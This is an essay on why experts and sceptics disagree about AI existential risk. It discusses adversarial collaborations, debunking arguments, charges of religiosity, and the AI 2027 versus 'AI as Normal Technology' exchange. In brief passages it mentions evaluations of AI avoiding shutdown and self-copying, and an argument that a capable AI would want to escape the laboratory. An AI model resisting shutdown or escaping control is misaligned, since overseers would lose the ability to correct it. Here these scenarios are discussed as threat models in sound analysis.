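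*Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a study that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May 2023. The institute asked 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics to work out together why they disagreed. The concerned group were all experts in the field, and most of the sceptics were "superforecasters", people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments. The concerned group put the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptics put it at 0.12%. To get from the lower figure to the higher one, a person would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 200.

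After weeks of discussion, neither group had moved much towards the other. The participants looked for questions whose answers, due by 2030, would change their minds. One of the best was whether evaluators would find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. They expected the answer to narrow the twenty-point gap by only about one percentage point. The journalist Dylan Matthews concluded that a lack of information or of exposure to other views doesn't explain the disagreement, because if it did, such intense exposure would have changed more minds.

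That counts against ignorance as the main explanation, at least for these 22 people. We can't tell from it whether they kept their views because of good reasons, stubbornness or unexamined assumptions. The institute had also chosen them because they disagreed strongly, so we can't infer from the size of the gap how divided experts are in general. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg et al., 2025), the version published in the journal *Risk Analysis*, includes "the limits of adversarial collaboration" in its subtitle.

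The groups' forecasts were much closer over a longer period. The concerned group gave a 40% chance of a broader set of very bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years, including a collapse in population or well-being, and the sceptics gave 30%. The questions differ, but this suggests that many of the sceptics didn't think AI was harmless. They may mainly have expected change to be slow enough for people to adapt, which would make the speed of AI progress one of their most important assumptions.

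Sceptics can share blind spots for the same reasons as believers. Superforecasters earn that title mostly on questions that resolve within months or a few years, where the safest guess is often that little will change. A group chosen this way could easily underestimate a rare break with the past. This explanation is plausible, but the study didn't test it, and the same is true of the claim that believers defer too much to Yudkowsky.

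Believers also disagree among themselves far more than one would expect in a closed community. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) lists estimates of the risk of an AI catastrophe, including about 50% for Christiano and almost 100% for Yudkowsky. Both have spent years in the same community, and its members have published some of the most detailed criticism of both. But two people who give the same scenario probabilities of 5% and 95% can argue about it for years without considering a different scenario that someone else proposes.

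### Leaving room for what nobody has thought of

One response is to reserve some probability for scenarios nobody has thought of. Suppose a forecaster reserves 20% and guesses that takeoff would be rapid in 30% of those scenarios. If she puts the probability of rapid takeoff at 95% in the scenarios she knows about, her overall probability falls to 82%. If she puts it at 1%, her overall probability rises to nearly 7%.

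A missing option could make takeoff either slower or faster, so the adjustment doesn't favour either side. Karnofsky's tools seemed to offer a safer path, while Byrnes's brain-like AI would make takeoff more sudden than most people now expect. Sempere thinks that unforeseen events such as wars and pandemics would mostly delay advanced AI. A forecaster who agrees might replace the 30% with 10%, which would give overall figures of 78% and about 3%. There is hardly any evidence to settle these numbers, but a forecaster who sets nothing aside is claiming that the list is complete, and that claim also needs support.

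## When is it fair to call an opposing view an unexamined belief?

Any community can leave a shared premise undefended, so people are tempted to assume that their opponents have done so. People on both sides of the AI debate make this accusation when they attribute the other side's forecast to faith, fear, complacency or self-interest instead of arguing that it is wrong.

### Charges in both directions

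In *The Rise of Silicon Valley's Techno-Religion* (2025), the New York Times reporter Cade Metz calls Lighthaven, a meeting place in Berkeley for people who worry about AI, a "temple". The philosopher Émile Torres says in *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?* (2026), by the news agency RNS, that these people and those who want AI to advance as fast as possible belong to one "secular religion", which promises immortality and a paradise in space, and that their quarrel is a family dispute. The investor Marc Andreessen, who wants fast progress, has called those who worry about AI an "apocalypse cult".

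The journalist Sigal Samuel uses a milder word, "worldview", in her Vox article *The AI doomers are not making an argument. They’re selling a worldview*. She means a set of assumptions, evidence, ways of making predictions, and values that support one another. Although the headline mentions only the doomers, Samuel thinks the view that AI is a normal technology is a worldview too. She found it hard to take both seriously at once, as with the drawing that looks like either a duck or a rabbit.

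Collier complained more specifically that the thesis of Yudkowsky and Soares's book seems "selectively permeable to evidence". She means that they cite facts about today's AI when the facts help them, and retreat to pure reasoning when they don't. Others say talk of extinction serves the industry. In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026) argues that AI companies use it to distract politicians from present harms such as discrimination and deepfakes. He works for AlgorithmWatch, a group that monitors automated decision-making.

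People who are less worried face similar charges. Yudkowsky and Soares write of researchers who hope to make superintelligence safe, "These are what the alchemists of old sounded like". Field warns that scepticism about AI safety could be catastrophic, and compares it to scepticism about climate science. Critics of the industry have suspected executives of dismissing the danger to avoid regulation.

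*Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of how speakers reason about AI risk, records explanations for both complacency and fear about AI. One is that people are complacent because no AI catastrophe has happened yet. Two speakers attributed the fear to a century of stories about robots taking over, and another attributed it to the status anxiety of men who are used to being the smartest person around.

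### What the origin of a belief can show

In the 1940s, C. S. Lewis coined the word *Bulverism* for assuming that your opponents are wrong and then explaining how they came to be wrong. He imagined a boy, Ezekiel Bulver, who hears his father argue that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third. Bulver's mother tells his father that he only says so because he is a man, and the boy concludes that he need never refute anyone again. Bulverism is a form of the *genetic fallacy*, the mistake of judging a claim only by where it came from.

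Lewis also gave the example of a man who does his accounts and concludes that he has plenty of money in the bank. If you suspect wishful thinking, you can't confirm it by studying his psychology. You have to do the sum yourself, and his psychology becomes relevant only if you find a mistake.

Sometimes we can't check a claim directly. If a man says he has money in the bank but won't show us his accounts, it matters whether he would say so even if the account were empty. A good *debunking argument* shows that people would hold a belief whether or not it was true. The belief may still be true, but the fact that they hold it is not evidence for it.

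In Bayesian terms, successful debunking reduces a likelihood ratio to 1. Suppose a reader gives rapid takeoff a 10% chance, then learns that a group of experts believes in it. She thinks they are four times as likely to believe it if it's true, so she moves to about 31%. If she then learns that they would have believed it either way, she should go back to 10%. She would need evidence against rapid takeoff to go lower.

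A partial bias weakens the evidence from the experts' belief but doesn't eliminate it. When the experts had a 90% chance of believing in rapid takeoff if it was coming and a 60% chance if it wasn't, the likelihood ratio is 1.5, and her estimate rises to about 14%.

Questioning the experts' motives also doesn't refute their published reasons, since anyone can check those. Motives matter most when outsiders have to take someone's word, as with the evidence that Anthropic redacted from METR's assessment.

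### Is it like a religion?

Zack Davis, a longtime member and critic of the community around LessWrong, questioned Metz about his article in August 2025. In *My Interview With Cade Metz*, Davis objected to the phrase "near-religious" and to Metz's mention, in an audio commentary, of "an argument based on faith". Davis said that an uncertain argument about probabilities is different from a leap of faith. Metz answered that nobody knows how to get from today's AI to one that could destroy humanity, that trends sometimes stop, and that his readers need to understand this gap. He added that people in the community make the comparison with religion themselves, often in stronger language. One reader of the interview pointed out that many Times readers are religious and may not take "near-religious" as an insult.

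Metz is right about the gap, but a forecast that AI will stop short of that level has one too. As Davis later wrote to him, someone who distrusts trends and stays agnostic is also making an uncertain argument. Calling only one side's view "faith" puts the whole burden of proof on that side, a habit Häggström called vulgopopperianism.

Davis also asked about Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind today's AI, whose independent impression is that the existential threat is above 50%. Hinton is very unlikely to have got this idea from the rationalists. Metz replied that many of Hinton's students disagree with him. Their disagreement is relevant to whether Hinton is right, but Davis was asking where the belief comes from. If people with no connection to a community reach the same conclusion as its members, membership can't be the whole explanation.

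In October, Metz met Davis again, along with Michael Vassar, a former head of Yudkowsky's institute, and Jessica Taylor, who used to work there. Metz asked where the comparison with religion fails. Taylor said that Mormons also have beliefs about space and the future of humanity but don't try to defend them in academic debates, whereas people who worry about AI think ordinary reasoning supports their case. This may be unfair to Mormon scholars, but the distinction is useful. Davis accepted that the community resembles a religion in some ways, such as when members argue about what Yudkowsky's essays really mean, but he said an outsider can still read the essays and check whether they appeal to reasoning and experiments or to divine revelation.

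Vassar fit Metz's description better. When Metz asked him to explain to someone with no background why AI would destroy the world, Vassar declined, saying "it's obvious before you think it through". This is a clear example of a believer refusing to examine a belief. But Taylor then gave Metz a reason, which was that an AI with almost any goal would want to escape from the laboratory. One person may hold a belief without examining it while another has examined it and can defend it. So the accusation is fair only against particular people, and someone who makes it against a whole view still has to answer that view's best defenders.

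Torres's broader version also groups together people with very different forecasts. Ozy Brennan, a rationalist writer, told RNS that Andreessen expects AI to change the world roughly as the internet did, while many safety advocates think it could kill everyone or make us immortal. Membership in a shared "religion" can't explain why either holds their particular forecast. The philosopher Seth Lazar also complained that Torres's account ignores the many strands in the history of AI that don't fit it.

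Torres was an evangelical Christian before taking up transhumanism, the movement to overcome the limits of the human body through technology. Torres says transhumanism filled "a religion-shaped hole", but now identifies as an "ardent apostate". This is good evidence about how one person came to believe in transhumanism, but an opponent could just as easily explain away Torres's present views as those of a disappointed convert.

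### A conclusion that outlived its premises

Collier's complaint is closer to a real debunking argument, because she gives evidence that the conclusion doesn't depend on the facts. In 2006 Yudkowsky assumed that programmers would write an advanced AI by hand, and argued that its values would change drastically as it improved itself. Companies now train AI on huge amounts of data instead of writing its values by hand, and in their book Yudkowsky and Soares give this as a reason to expect alien values. Collier observes that almost everything about the technology has changed since 2008, while the story has stayed the same.

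But someone can honestly reach the same conclusion from different premises. An engineer who warns that a wooden bridge will rot, and then that its steel replacement will rust, may be right both times. Collier acknowledges that Yudkowsky and Soares would say the danger comes from superintelligence itself, however people build it. Yudkowsky has also changed his mind about important things. He founded his institute in 2000 to build a superintelligence but later decided this was too dangerous. He has admitted he was wrong to dismiss neural networks, and Taylor recalled him conceding that AI had stayed near human level for longer than he expected.

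To show that the belief is insensitive to evidence, a critic would need to know which findings Yudkowsky and Soares had said in advance would reassure them, and how they reacted when such findings arrived. Researchers could also test readers who expect catastrophe by describing a safety study to them, telling half that the AI behaved well and half that it behaved badly. If those given the reassuring result rated the same methods as much weaker, that would be direct evidence of selective treatment, and the same test would work on sceptics.

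Collier has less evidence, mostly from one book. It supports her criticism that the book doesn't engage properly with what people have learned since 2008. It is weaker support for Barnett and colleagues' charge that nothing could change the minds of the book's authors.

### Who profits from which belief?

The tobacco industry is a famous precedent for the idea that sceptics are protecting their income. Kayser-Bril recounts that executives of several American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York in December 1953 and decided to call for more research instead of directly disputing the evidence that smoking was harmful. If a businessman would say "the evidence is too weak" however strong it was, his doubts should count for nothing.

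Debunking scepticism about AI in this way would require comparable evidence. For example, internal documents might show executives privately expecting a rapid takeoff while publicly dismissing the idea. Or researchers surveyed over time might become more sceptical after joining an AI company, without having learned anything that would justify the change.

Field's survey is a rough check on the charge that scepticism comes mainly from money, and it doesn't support it very well. If the charge were true, people in industry should be clearly more sceptical than academics, but each group was slightly more sceptical on some questions. The samples were small and some academics take money from industry, so the charge could still be true of some people.

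Kayser-Bril starts from the same motive but concludes the opposite, that AI companies profit by exaggerating the danger. His evidence is mostly about timing. In March 2023, Elon Musk and other executives called for a moratorium on new language models, but none of them observed it. That September, the president of the European Commission repeated a warning about extinction and praised the voluntary rules that AI companies had designed. A few months later, he says, she pushed to weaken much of the EU's AI Act.

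This would fit a cynical strategy, but also executives who are sincerely worried and expect their rivals to carry on regardless. Kayser-Bril has no evidence of a meeting like the one at the Plaza Hotel. He suggests that the executives may have secretly agreed on the strategy, but thinks it more likely that they just noticed how well the story worked. Yudkowsky was making much the same argument in 2008, when there was no large AI industry to protect.

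If the profit motive can explain both why a company plays down the danger and why it plays it up, knowing the motive doesn't help us predict which it will do.

El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, calls the case for existential risk an "ideological distraction" from the concentration of power in a few companies. He at least follows Lewis's order by first trying to show that the case is wrong. He argues that nobody has observed an AI improving itself in a sustained way, and that human researchers produced every major design advance from 2023 to 2025. He also says that research spending is buying smaller gains. Between 2021 and 2025, the yearly gain on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, fell from 16.1 points to 3.6, even as spending rose almost fivefold.

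The last argument is weak because nobody can score more than 100% on a test, so gains have to shrink as scores approach the top. The others are weaker than when El Louadi wrote them. Nobody has yet demonstrated sustained self-improvement, but by August 2026 AI was doing about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development with only high-level supervision. El Louadi's explanation of why people believe in the danger is only as good as his case that they are mistaken, so it is now weaker too.

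### Turning accusations into claims

A critic can often restate a charge about someone's attitude as a claim that the other person could accept or dispute. For example, *Intelligence Isn’t Ineffable*, on the book's website, says that AI today "looks more like alchemy than like chemistry". This is a claim about the state of a science, namely that developers get impressive results without a theory that explains them. An optimist can agree, or can point to what researchers do understand.

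The remark about what alchemists "sounded like" is harder to answer. Collier objects in a footnote that real alchemists' writings were painfully specific, and that Isaac Newton's alchemical notes sound much like his physics. If so, tone could not have shown which of Newton's projects would succeed. She thinks the real disagreement is about how AI's abilities will progress and what it will take to control them, and both sides can offer evidence about that.

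It also helps to state an opponent's view in terms the opponent accepts. The economist Bryan Caplan proposed a strict version, the "ideological Turing test", in which you have to write as your opponents would and fool a judge who is trying to pick out the impostor. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) does some of this for the sceptics. It sets out their arguments systematically before evaluating them, because they had mostly made their case in opinion pieces and on social media and had published hardly any systematic scholarly defence of it. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), in *AI going rogue?*, examine the "tacit assumptions" behind existential AI risk. Naming an assumption lets the other side defend it, which is more useful than insulting them by calling their whole view a religion.

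People who agree with a conclusion can also criticise bad arguments for it, and their objections are hard to dismiss as hostile. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, once argued that AI needn't stop at human level because each generation of geniuses and athletes surpasses the last. A reader who shared the group's overall view replied that athletes improve by shrinking margins, so the example suggests a limit not far above the present record.

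### *AI 2027* and "AI as Normal Technology"

Two works published in April 2025 began an instructive exchange. *AI 2027* predicts that progress will accelerate sharply once AI automates AI research. "AI as Normal Technology", by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that AI will change society gradually, as electricity and the internet did, because people and institutions take a long time to adopt even very capable technology.

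In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project replied that its "biggest disagreement" with Narayanan and Kapoor "is paradigmatic". It explained that it expects AI to start improving itself within two to ten years and to overcome most of the limits they describe. It then disputed six of their claims in detail, quoting each at length.

Narayanan and Kapoor answered in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that the reply "mostly talks past us". The AI Futures Project thought self-improvement was the crux and was surprised that Narayanan and Kapoor had barely discussed it. They had said little about it because they don't think it matters much. In their view, the obstacles to building and using powerful AI lie largely outside the AI, so an AI can't remove them by improving its own design. They also noted that two contradictory worldviews can each seem almost tautological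 to the people who hold them. This describes an unexamined belief well, and they applied it to themselves as well as to their opponents.

Their dispute about forecasting shows how the misunderstandings arose. Narayanan and Kapoor had predicted that AI won't be meaningfully better at forecasting events such as elections than trained teams of people using simple software. The AI Futures Project objected that our ancestors on the African savanna didn't need perfect forecasts, so evolution is unlikely to have brought us to the limit of forecasting ability. Narayanan and Kapoor were baffled, because they had argued at length that human ability depends more on tools and training than on biology.

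The AI Futures Project had also made a better argument, which didn't depend on biology. The best forecasters seemed to be pundits in 1980, individual superforecasters in 2010 and teams of superforecasters by 2020, so anyone who assumed that the current best had reached the limit would have been wrong each time. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that the limit itself moves as data and training improve. Both sides could test their remaining disagreement in a tournament if they first agreed on which tools the human team may use. This matters because an AI will have trouble winning by much against a team that can consult it.

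The two sides disagreed even about the present. Narayanan and Kapoor cited a study in which 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. The AI Futures Project thought hours were the wrong measure, because a government official could get a tariff policy from a chatbot in one session. Both had a point, and more data on hours wouldn't have settled the disagreement until they agreed on what to measure.

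Narayanan and Kapoor decided that another written rebuttal would probably miss the other side's point too. They preferred moderated conversations and had held eight to ten in a year. In conversation, people can correct a misunderstanding immediately, and they are more willing to ask stupid questions if they can edit the transcript before anyone else sees it.

In July 2025, members of both groups looked for strong disagreements about the near future at a two-day workshop and were surprised to find none. The AI researcher Nicholas Carlini then drafted a joint text, which the two groups rewrote until they thought it represented their views. Asterisk published it in November as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, with edits by Collier.

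The text lists eleven points of agreement. The most important use "strong AGI" to mean AI that can do virtually everything the best people can do, but faster and more cheaply. Both groups agree that AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI exists, and that it won't be one if companies build and deploy strong AGI within the next decade. They also agree that nobody has solved alignment, that AI shouldn't control critical systems, and that governments should watch for a secret intelligence explosion.

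So the groups no longer disagree about what strong AGI would mean if it came soon. The table shows some of the questions they did not settle.

| Question | Authors of *AI 2027* | Narayanan and Kapoor |
|---|---|---|
| Will automated AI research lead to superintelligence? | Probably, within a decade | No, because obstacles outside the AI will slow it down |
| Can companies develop strong AGI in the laboratory? | Yes, and present systems are early signs of it | No, it needs slow feedback from the real world |
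| How much do test scores reveal about practical ability? | Some of them are important evidence | Little, and people will outperform AI at many jobs for at least 50 years |
| Can people control very capable AI without solving alignment? | Only while it is fairly weak | Other controls can do much of the work |

The two groups agree less than some of their shared statements suggest. Both wrote that strong AGI will probably not arrive before 2029, but "probably not" can describe a 45% chance or a 1% chance. The statement was barely true for Kokotajlo, whose median date was 2030, while Narayanan and Kapoor didn't expect strong AGI any time soon.

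A joint text by two opponents is good evidence of what both sides believe, but much weaker evidence that they are right. In this one, both sides agreed that in early 2029 AI probably still wouldn't be able to make new scientific discoveries independently. The wave of mathematical results in 2026 has already made that doubtful, at least if mathematics counts as science. Both sides also expected partial automation to speed up AI research, "but not dramatically so", though METR has since estimated that progress at Anthropic has about doubled.

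The text is still useful to anyone following the evidence, because it identifies events that shouldn't change their mind. Neither group would be surprised if AI in 2029 still sometimes failed to book a flight, or if it had beaten human experts on nearly all of today's tests.

Both groups have also taken some risk of being shown wrong. *AI 2027* reported that its median dates for strong AGI had moved back by two to four years since April. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, and that strong AGI within a decade would mean their view had failed. But they added that a new breakthrough in ability shouldn't count against them, because their thesis is about how slowly the effects spread. This is consistent, but it means that few early results could count against their thesis.

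The groups said they were working on measurements that would show which future is coming. One reader of the joint text suggested a good first case, in which AI does 60–70% of the work of AI research but people still have to supply the new ideas. The reader asked whether AI would then still be a normal technology, or whether the acceleration that *AI 2027* describes would already have begun. If the groups answered before AI reached that share, they would have a prediction to check.
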